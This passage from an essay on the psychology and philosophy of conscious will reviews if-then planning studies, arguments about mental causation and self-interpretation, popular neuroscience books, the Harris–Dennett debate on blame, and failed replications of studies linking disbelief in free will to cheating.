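The correction matters because journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, so a pooled average of published studies tends to be too high. Another correction method barely changed the overall figure of 0.36. The strictest method still left an effect reliably above zero, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.22.

Many of the outcomes are also self-reports. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, included only trials whose comparison groups were also encouraged to eat more fruit and vegetables, but without if-then plans. The planners reported eating 0.29 of a portion more per day than the comparison groups. Someone who has just written a plan to eat an apple at lunch may be inclined to remember eating it, and the researchers did not check the reports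 in any of these trials.

Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers studied 287,228 registered Democrats. Callers asked some of them whether they would vote, and then what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. According to official records, 43.8% of the people on the call list voted, compared with 42.9% of those who received no call. Many people on the list never answered, and The Behavioral Scientist gives an estimated effect of 4.1 percentage points for those the callers reached. Comparing these groups can't separate the effect of making a plan from the effect of a phone call about the election.

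Most planning studies compare people who make a plan with people who only set a goal, so *d* measures what one kind of conscious thought adds to another. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, a review, points out that the comparison groups in the 2006 analysis had mostly formed goal intentions, which already help. But goals on their own seem to do less than people expect. Thomas Webb and Sheeran pooled experiments that succeeded in changing people's goal intentions, and found that the change accounted for only about 3% of the variation in what people did afterwards.

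Gollwitzer's explanation of how plans work limits what they can show about conscious will. Making a plan keeps the chosen situation in mind, so the person notices it more easily, and links it to the chosen action, which then tends to follow without a fresh decision. Gollwitzer and Brandstatter (1997), in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, found that people with such plans acted as soon as the opportunity came. The coffee drinker who sees a full cup may therefore ask whose it is before she has consciously thought of asking. Her conscious plan could still be the reason she asked, even if her thoughts in the last second did nothing, as Wegner suspected.

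Plans can also stop an action. In an experiment by Caterina Gawrilow and Gollwitzer, children had to press a key when they saw a picture, except when a sound came with it. Some only aimed to hold back when they heard the sound, while others also learned the plan "If I hear a tone, I will not press any key!" The plan helped children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder but not the other children. Libet looked for a veto in the last tenth of a second before a movement, but a person can evidently prepare a veto well in advance.

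### Other thoughts on request

Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs (2011), in *Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?*, collected experiments on many kinds of conscious thought. The hypothesis they sought to refute was Huxley's view that consciousness has no more effect on behaviour than a steam whistle has on a locomotive. They included only experiments that randomly assigned people to think about something, or to think about it in a particular way, and then measured behaviour. They excluded studies that only asked people what they would do, and reluctantly accepted people's own reports of what they had done.

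In one of these experiments, some people imagined having cable television while others only received the same information about it. Two or three months later, those who had imagined it were more likely to subscribe. In another, students who imagined themselves studying hard and answering the questions got better marks in an exam, while those who imagined getting a very high mark did not improve significantly. People who imagined eating a lot of a particular sweet later ate less of it than people who imagined eating a little.

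Robert Woolfolk and colleagues ran a similar experiment with golf in 1985. After measuring how well students putted, they asked some to picture the ball going in, others to picture it just missing, and a third group to picture putting without further instructions. The students who imagined success improved substantially compared with the third group, and those who imagined a near miss got worse. Both results count against the view that conscious thoughts are like a steam whistle, with no effect on behaviour, since imagining a miss also changed how students putted. Nahmias makes the same point about Wegner's own research on unwanted thoughts, in which trying not to think of a white bear tends to bring the bear to mind.

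Baumeister and colleagues set out to gather the best evidence for conscious causes, so their review can't show how often conscious thought affects behaviour. Some findings are also shaky. For example, experiments on whether imagining oneself voting makes one more likely to vote have given mixed results. But under the steam whistle hypothesis, conscious thought has no effect on behaviour at all, so a few sound experiments that find an effect are enough to refute it. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that conscious thoughts often affect behaviour indirectly and after a delay, and that almost every action probably mixes conscious and unconscious processes.

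They also dismissed the argument that a conscious thought can't be a cause if a brain event came before it. Borrowing a comparison from Mele, they pointed out that a burning fuse still sets off a bomb even though someone lit a match first. *Conscious Thoughts and the Causation of Behavior* (Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs, 2015) turned the generalisation objection on Libet, arguing that even if consciousness proved irrelevant to arbitrary finger movements, that would tell us little about most human actions, which people often plan and which usually mean something to them.

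### What awareness adds

Someone who thinks that conscious will is an illusion can accept all these results. When a researcher asks a woman to write down when she will phone the clinic, her brain has to read the question, recall what she is doing that week and store a link between a time and an action. She is aware of some of this. The stored link later prompts her to phone, and it might have worked just as well if she had never been aware of it. The experiment shows that the request made a difference. But the request may have started brain processes that produced both her awareness of the plan and the phone call, just as a fall in air pressure both moves a barometer's needle and brings a storm.

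Baumeister and colleagues saw this difficulty and excluded experiments that made people self-conscious by putting them in front of a mirror, because the mirror might have worked unconsciously. For the hardest cases, they relied on research suggesting that people can unconsciously take in single words but not sentences. If this is right, a written plan can affect people only if they read it consciously. That is evidence that awareness accompanies the kind of processing that plans need, but it doesn't show that awareness contributes to that processing.

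Behind this reply is the general argument for epiphenomenalism, also known as the problem of mental causation, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim put in its best-known form. Applied to the coffee drinker, it goes as follows:

1. A state of her brain is sufficient to cause her arm to move.
2. Apart from rare coincidences, as when two bullets hit a target at the same instant, an event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes.
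3. So if her experience of deciding is something separate from the state of her brain, it doesn't cause her arm to move.

One answer is that her decision and the brain state are the same thing, so "her decision moved her arm" and "that brain state moved her arm" describe the same cause, just as "water" and "H₂O" name the same liquid. Others accept that the two are distinct but say that both can cause the movement. Nahmias compares decisions to genes, which have effects even though they consist of DNA. He also points out that if the activity of brain cells means that decisions have no effects, then the activity of the particles that make up the cells should mean that the cells have none. So anyone who says that her neurons moved her arm and her decision didn't has to explain why the argument doesn't apply to neurons too.

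Kim thought that scientists could in principle fully explain an intention by what it does in the brain, as they can with a gene, so the intention can still have effects. He doubted that they could do this for the way experiences feel. On this view, the coffee drinker's intention can move her arm, but it is still unclear how the feeling of having that intention could affect anything.

This distinction also reveals a gap in Nahmias's own proposal. He argues that the brain processes behind conscious intentions have their effects because they represent possible actions, which lets a person compare them and adjust or hold back. But an unconscious process might represent actions too. His argument is therefore a good defence of the claim that intentions affect behaviour, but a weaker defence of the claim that it matters whether they are conscious.

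Jordan (2013), in *The wild ways of conscious will*, thinks it is a mistake to ask what triggers a movement. Most theories of the mind, including the view that experiences are brain states, allow scientists to explain behaviour without mentioning consciousness. Jordan proposes that conscious will constrains the systems that control action, so that they tend towards an outcome, rather than triggering movements. A tango dancer, for example, keeps track of her limbs, her distance from her partner and the course of the whole dance at once. Constraint is a good description of what a plan does, but a constraint has to affect what happens, so we can still ask whether it would have the same effect without awareness.

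Wegner's diagram leaves open whether the brain processes behind conscious intentions influence those that produce movement, which researchers could test. But no experiment could remove only the feeling while leaving the brain state exactly as it was. If an illusionist relies on Kim's problem, the experiments on séances, shared computer mice and readiness potentials become irrelevant, because the problem applies equally to a feeling that is always accurate.

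To test what awareness adds, researchers would have to give the same plan to people who are aware of it and people who are not. They could show an if-then plan so faintly that participants only sometimes notice it, then check whether it affects behaviour when they don't. If the unnoticed plans failed, awareness might be necessary, or the faint words might not have registered. The researchers would therefore also need evidence that participants took in the words equally well whether or not they noticed them, such as how accurately they guessed the words afterwards. Alternatively, once a plan had registered, researchers could use magnetic pulses to disrupt the brain activity that makes it available for report. If people could no longer report the plan but still carried it out, awareness at that stage would be unnecessary.

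### Whether anyone consciously decides

Carruthers has a stronger argument, based on how we know our own minds, which doesn't depend on timing or on cases where the feeling of will goes wrong. We find out what other people have decided by interpreting what they say and do, using a set of abilities that psychologists call mindreading. Carruthers thinks we find out about our own decisions with the same abilities. We have more evidence in our own case, such as inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings, but all of it is sensory, and a decision is not a sensation.

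He thinks that a similar limit applies to working memory, the small store of material that the mind keeps active for reasoning and report. According to a version of the argument on Oxford University Press's blog, working memory holds images and other sensory material, but not beliefs, goals or decisions. For example, when a student is learning French words, what she reads sparks other ideas and memories, and unconscious processes check how relevant they are to her goals before any of them can become conscious.

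Suppose the coffee drinker says to herself, "I'll have a coffee." Carruthers sees two possibilities. The sentence may express a decision she has already made unconsciously. Or it may help bring a decision about, because she hears the sentence in her mind, believes she has decided, and wants to do what she has decided. An unconscious process must then combine this belief and this desire before she is set to act. A decision is supposed to settle what one will do, without further reasoning about whether to do it. In both cases, the only conscious event is the sentence, which doesn't settle what she will do.

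Carruthers's claim is narrower than the inefficacy claim. He denies only that the conscious thought is itself the decision. He allows that inner speech affects behaviour, and can therefore accept that writing down a plan makes people more likely to go for screening, so none of the planning experiments count against his view. In *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, an interview in Scientific American, he takes the same view of conscious thought and judgement as he does of volition.

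Many psychologists would reply that we have two kinds of reasoning. One is fast, automatic and unconscious, while the other is slow and conscious and often uses inner speech. On this view, when the coffee drinker thinks it over and concludes "I'll have a coffee", that conclusion is her decision at the slower level. Carruthers answers that the slow kind depends on the fast kind at every step, and that her sentence leads to action only because fast, unconscious processes interpret it and supply the desire to carry it out. Although Evans is a leading defender of the two kinds of reasoning, he accepts this in *Introspection, confabulation, and dual-process theory* (2009) and agrees that the slower system is conscious "only in an illusory sense".

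The philosopher Keith Frankish argues that conscious decisions are commitments we make to ourselves and keep because we want to be consistent. A signature on a contract settles a sale, although nothing would change hands if the parties didn't care about keeping contracts. In the same way, the coffee drinker's sentence could settle what she does, even though its effect depends on an unconscious desire to stick to her decisions. Carruthers can reply that the sentence settles nothing, because she wouldn't get the coffee if a stronger desire outweighed that one. But people abandon decisions of every kind, including any they make unconsciously, so if a decision has to be impossible to abandon, there may be no decisions at all.

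Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a decision. Mele defines a decision as a momentary act of forming an intention. If he is right, and the coffee drinker's intention forms only after she has interpreted her own inner speech, then her inner speech was not the decision. Frankish uses the word more loosely, but his use may be closer to what people care about, which is whether thinking things over consciously affects what they do.

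Carruthers also assumes that we can't be conscious of a decision if we know about it only by interpretation. But sight depends on a lot of unconscious interpretation, and we still consciously see faces. His argument works only if knowing our own decisions is more like working out what a friend is thinking than like recognising the friend's face. His evidence for this comes largely from confabulation.

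The generalisation objection applies here too. Confabulation shows that people sometimes interpret themselves, but they might also know some of their decisions more directly. Carruthers, like Wegner, thinks it is simpler to suppose that people always use one method. Sharlow points out that an account pieced together afterwards may still be accurate, just as a person who sees broken glass and tyre marks may correctly conclude that there has been a crash. Some people also report thoughts that come with no words or images, which seems to count against the idea that we know our thoughts only through sensory clues. Carruthers replies that people interpret themselves too quickly to notice that they are doing so. That may be true, but then his theory predicts the same reports as its rival.

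## Popular books on neuroscience, free will and responsibility

Most people come across the arguments about conscious will in popular books. Five of the best known draw on many of the same experiments, but their authors disagree about whether anyone is to blame for anything.

### Five books and three claims

Gazzaniga's *Who's in Charge?* (2011) grew out of his split-brain research. He thinks specialised systems throughout the brain carry out most mental processing, and the interpreter in the left hemisphere then produces the sense of a single self in charge. This is a version of the inference claim, although it generalises from a few unusual patients to everyone.

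He rejects the claim that people aren't responsible for their actions. He thinks responsibility exists between people, so looking for it inside one brain is like trying to understand traffic by taking a car apart. On this view, Libet's results don't undermine responsibility, but the view also makes it hard to say when a society is wrong to blame someone. Medieval courts put pigs on trial, for example, but the pigs weren't guilty just because people agreed to try them.

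Sam Harris, a writer who trained in neuroscience, published *Free Will* in 2012. He relied on Libet's experiments, brain scans by Soon and colleagues, and recordings from single nerve cells, and he treated as settled that the brain determines what a person will do before she is aware of deciding. That went beyond the evidence, since the scans predicted choices only weakly and people can still cancel a movement after the readiness potential has begun. Schurger's model, which does not require an early decision, was also published in 2012.

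But Harris does not make the inefficacy claim. In *Free Will and "Free Will"* (2012), an essay on his differences with Dennett, he imagines learning Mandarin by taking classes and hiring a tutor. He says his efforts would be the cause of his speaking it, even though earlier events caused the efforts. His main argument is about what choosing feels like and does not depend on Libet's experiments.

In *Being You* (2021), the neuroscientist Anil Seth treats perception as the brain's best guess about the causes of its signals, and the feeling of will as a similar guess that an action came from within. He thinks the feeling marks actions that depended more on the person's own goals than on her immediate surroundings, and helps her to act differently next time. Unlike Wegner, he doesn't conclude that it is an illusion. Seth discusses Schurger as well as Libet, so his account of the timing evidence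 is less outdated than Harris's. His suggestion that the experience of willing helps to bring the action about is less well supported, because even the planning experiments don't isolate the feeling.

Robert Sapolsky, a biologist at Stanford, makes the no-responsibility claim in its strongest form in *Determined* (2023). He traces an act back through the previous few seconds, that morning's hormones, adolescence, childhood, the womb, genes and culture. He thinks what matters is where an intention came from, rather than whether it came before or after some brain activity. His argument therefore does not rest on Libet, and it would stand even if the coffee drinker's conscious decision had moved her arm.

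Some of his evidence is weak. He cites research suggesting that a bad smell in the room makes people's social judgements harsher, but researchers have had trouble reproducing effects of disgust on moral judgement. His argument depends little on any single study, since his point is that every act has a history. But he also needs the premise that people can't deserve blame for acts whose causes lie outside their control. Biology can't establish this premise, and compatibilists deny it.

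Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist in Dublin, defends agency in *Free Agents* (2023) and rejects both the inefficacy claim and the no-responsibility claim. He traces agency from single cells that move towards food to animals that compare possible actions before choosing one. He argues that physics does not fix every detail of what happens next in a brain, which leaves room for the whole organism's goals and reasons to settle what it does. Schurger's work fits this view because it suggests that neural noise determines when people move if they have no reason to prefer one moment over another.

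Mitchell goes further than the experiments allow, because the random steps in Schurger's equation may represent events that have sufficient causes but are too small to track. His evolutionary account is good evidence that animals act for reasons, but it leaves open how far those reasons have to be conscious.

| Author | Inference claim | Inefficacy claim | No-responsibility claim |
|---|---|---|---|
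| Gazzaniga | Accepts | Takes no firm position | Rejects |
| Harris | Agrees that the feeling of authorship misleads | Rejects | Accepts for deserved blame |
| Seth | Accepts, but denies that the feeling is an illusion | Rejects | Leaves largely open |
| Sapolsky | Does not need it | Does not need it | Accepts |
| Mitchell | Allows that people can mistake their reasons | Rejects | Rejects |

### Harris and Dennett

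Harris and Dennett were friends who agreed about more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Neither believed in traditional free will, the ability to choose differently with everything in the universe, including one's brain, exactly as it was. Both thought that chance events in the brain would not provide it, and that planning and effort make a difference even if earlier causes determine them.

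In his book, Harris compared compatibilism to theology. Dennett responded in January 2014 with a long review, which a philosophy journal later published as *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017). Harris answered within weeks in *The Marionette's Lament* (2014).

Harris's best argument starts from the experience of choosing. When he has coffee instead of tea, he says, events in his brain that he could neither inspect nor influence make the choice. He argues that anyone who pays close attention will notice that thoughts and intentions simply appear. He compares the feeling of being their author to the impression of seeing a whole room sharply at once, which also disappears when we check it.

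Dennett replied that Harris can influence those events, just not at the moment they take effect. Once a serve is on its way, a tennis player can't intervene in the processes that select a lob or a hard backhand. But she has shaped them by practising, so her strokes are still under her control. Similarly, the coffee drinker can remind herself tonight that coffee keeps her awake, and tomorrow she may find herself wanting tea.

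Harris could ask where the wish to remind herself came from. In *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom* (2017), Dennett points out that no controller can control all of its own controls. If that meant it controlled nothing, control would not exist, and engineers who design self-steering drones would be studying something imaginary. This seems to me a good answer to the claim that people lack control, but Harris also made a claim about how choosing feels.

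Harris said that people may know that much of their brain activity is unconscious but still feel that they are the conscious source of what they do. He said that telling them the unnoticed causes are also part of them is like telling them they are made of stardust, which is true but isn't how they feel. He compared Dennett to someone who reassures believers in Atlantis that it exists and is Sicily.

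Dennett preferred to compare free will to a sunset. When people learned that the Earth turns, they didn't conclude that the sun didn't exist. Harris replied that the sun is real but the belief that it circles the Earth is false, and that free will corresponds to the false belief.

Which comparison is better depends partly on what people mean by free will. Dennett cited a 2005 study by Nahmias and colleagues in which 60% to 80% of participants gave answers that fit compatibilism. Harris thought the participants had probably not grasped what determinism implies, a worry the researchers had raised themselves. But a survey can't settle the argument, because Dennett thought a confused popular idea could be worth repairing.

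They also argued about J. L. Austin's example of a missed short putt. Austin had written that he might be sure he could have holed it with conditions precisely as they were. Dennett thought this was a mistake central to the debate. He argued that we find out what a golfer can do by watching many putts in slightly different conditions. Similarly, a car travelling at 60 miles an hour can do 80, but only with more pressure on the accelerator. In his view, "could have done otherwise" describes a general ability, which is compatible with determinism.

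Harris accepted this as an account of ability. But he objected that we blame people for particular acts, and if every atom were in the same state, Austin would miss that putt a trillion times in a row. If he missed because he didn't try hard enough, he couldn't have tried harder either. Harris thought blaming him makes sense only as a way to get him to try harder next time.

By this stage, Dennett and Harris agreed about everything that happened on the putting green. Dennett called Harris "a compatibilist in everything but name", and Harris accused Dennett of trying to save the ordinary notion of blame. They still disagreed about what it takes to deserve blame, a question that facts about brains can inform but not settle.

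### From control to deserved blame

In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* (2017), Derk Pereboom, a philosopher who sides with Harris, identifies the kind of responsibility at issue as basic desert. A person deserves blame in this sense if she deserves it just because she did something she knew was wrong, regardless of the consequences of blaming her. Pereboom denies that anyone deserves blame in this sense, but he still thinks we can protest against wrongdoing, protect ourselves from it and ask wrongdoers to change.

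Sceptics can base this conclusion on claims about consciousness. Gregg Caruso, who debated Dennett on free will, has argued that people lack the conscious control that basic desert requires. To deserve blame, a person must control what she does and know what she is doing. We excuse a sleepwalker because his act doesn't come from reasons he is aware of and accepts. If unconscious processes produce our actions and our conscious reasons play no part, we are all in much the same position as the sleepwalker.

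This argument works only if the inefficacy claim is true of most actions, and the evidence from timing and from mistaken feelings of control doesn't establish that. Caruso also supports his sceptical conclusion with a separate argument that nobody can deserve blame for what is ultimately a matter of luck.

In *Experience and Autonomy*, a chapter in a book edited by Caruso, the philosopher Tom Clark argues that unconscious influences on what people decide are a more serious worry than brain activity that precedes conscious decisions. Libet's students lost nothing by not knowing what set off an arbitrary wrist movement. But a manager who believes in treating applicants equally may reject one because of a bias she is unaware of. Her conscious decision causes the rejection, yet it doesn't reflect the values she would defend.

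Many compatibilists would still hold her responsible. George Sher uses the example of a gangster in the film *Pulp Fiction* who waves a loaded gun about in a car and accidentally shoots a passenger. He didn't mean to fire, but the carelessness was his own. Dennett makes a similar point with someone who says "thank you" out of habit. She is unaware of what makes her say it, but she would have kept quiet if she'd had a reason to. A factory worker can even make a conscious choice that protects her weeks later without any further decision, by handcuffing herself to safety levers that pull her hands clear of a press.

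For Dennett, then, the people we can fairly punish or reward are those who can generally respond to warnings, threats and promises. People differ in these abilities in ways we can observe. Clark adds that responsibility depends on having such capacities, not on the experience that accompanies them. We would have to hold a sophisticated enough robot responsible to guide its behaviour, even if it felt nothing.

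Pereboom thinks that even these capacities are not enough for basic desert, and he argues for this without any claim about consciousness. In his example, a man called Plum is deciding whether to kill White for personal gain. Just before Plum starts to think it over, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, and he decides to kill. Plum wants to act on his desire, nothing compels him, and he would have held back in some cases where his reasons were different. He seems to meet the compatibilist's conditions, but many people think he doesn't deserve punishment. Pereboom then changes the case in small steps until only ordinary causes such as upbringing remain, and challenges compatibilists to say at which step Plum begins to deserve blame.

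Dennett had already objected to this way of thinking when he criticised the marionette strings on the cover of Harris's book. He argued that a manipulator has aims of his own and can adjust his methods to defeat ours, but the rest of the world has no such aims. Someone who picks a ripe apple because of the sunlight it reflects is controlling herself with information from the apple, and no puppeteer is involved. Harris replied that he never meant to suggest a puppeteer, only that chance and necessity move us.

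Dennett's distinction explains why we should fear neuroscientists with buttons more than we fear apples. It is less clear that the distinction affects what Plum deserves, since he has no more control over his upbringing than over the button. Perhaps we excuse him partly because we can blame the neuroscientists. But someone who has followed Pereboom's steps can reasonably ask why Plum should be guiltier when there is no one else to blame.

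The philosopher Bruce Waller illustrates the point with two women, Ann and Barbara. Both have the abilities that Dennett requires, but Barbara chooses well and Ann chooses badly because of causes beyond their control. Dennett replied that their brains might be equally good, with something like a coin flip making the difference, and that no coherent view can remove luck from life. In *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will*, Lemos (2017) judges that Dennett answers Harris thoughtfully but remains open to Waller's criticisms. I think Lemos is right about basic desert, because if only a coin flip separates the two women, it is hard to see why Ann should deserve to suffer for choosing badly.

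Dennett held that people deserve penalties in the sense that they knowingly broke rules they had tacitly agreed to, which is not basic desert. He compared punishment to the yellow and red cards in football. Referees don't make allowances for a player's upbringing, and players accept the rules because the game would not be worth playing without them. Pereboom answers that penalties justified this way are really incentives, and that calling them deserved adds nothing.

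The difference could matter in court. Pereboom accepts fines and probably short prison terms as deterrents. He compares locking up dangerous offenders to quarantining people with an infectious disease, who may have done nothing wrong. On this view, the state could confine people only as much as public safety requires and would have to try to rehabilitate them. Dennett also wanted to reform American prisons, which he called barbaric, but he feared that treating every offender as a patient would lead to "therapy" without a fixed end, whereas a deserved sentence at least has a limit. Harris mainly hoped that people would stop hating wrongdoers once they understood how genes and experience had made them what they are.

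### Telling people that free will is an illusion

If giving up belief in free will made people behave worse, sceptics would have a reason to keep quiet even if they were right. Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported evidence of this in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008), which Gazzaniga and other writers repeated. They had 30 students read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick that either called free will an illusion or didn't mention it. The students then did 20 sums in their heads. The experimenters told them that a fault made the computer show each answer unless they pressed the space bar. Students who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear 14 times on average, and the others about 10 times.

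Doing nothing counted as cheating in this task, so the passage might have made students passive rather than dishonest. A second experiment had 119 usable participants, some of whom read determinist statements such as "Ultimately, we are biological computers". Three of the five groups marked their own answers to exam questions, shredded the sheets and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. Those who had read the determinist statements took the most money.

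The statistics are weaker than they first appeared. The experimenters knew only the average amount taken in each small session, not what each student took. The published analysis found a clear difference among the five conditions (p < 0.01). In a version with corrected statistics, Vohs and Schooler report a difference that just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068), although the determinist group's average was still significantly higher than that of the other four groups combined. In the first experiment, the averages and spreads they give imply a *t* value of about 2.4, not the 3.04 they report. That is still significant, but with a sample of only 30, chance could have affected the result considerably.

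Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the results. Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla found that reading arguments against free will had no effect on cheating. Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, asked whether a hard passage and an unreliable questionnaire might explain that failure. They revised the materials and concluded that the revisions "did not matter", as quoted in FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in a database of replications. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020), in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, ran five studies with about 2,500 people in total. They found it hard to shift people's beliefs reliably and called their efforts "largely unsuccessful".

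Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Messages against free will did lower belief in it, by 0.29 on a scale much like the *d* of the planning studies, and the effect faded during the session. Effects on behaviour were much less certain:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | After correction for small-study bias |
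|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour and attitudes | 23 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Punishing others | 9 | −0.15 | 0.00 |

The correction matters because the small experiments showed large effects and the large ones tended to show none. The correction is unreliable for the last three outcomes because there were so few experiments. Another test, of how the significant results were distributed across all outcomes, gave no clear evidence for or against an effect. Genschow and colleagues concluded that the messages change beliefs slightly, and that there is not enough evidence that they change behaviour.

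This weakens both the warning that scepticism about free will will make people dishonest and Harris's hope that it will make them less vengeful. The evidence is limited, though, because reading a few pages in a laboratory is very different from growing up in a society that doesn't believe in free will. The messages also lowered belief in a soul separate from the body about as much as belief in free will, so even a reliable change in behaviour would not show which of the two beliefs had caused it.
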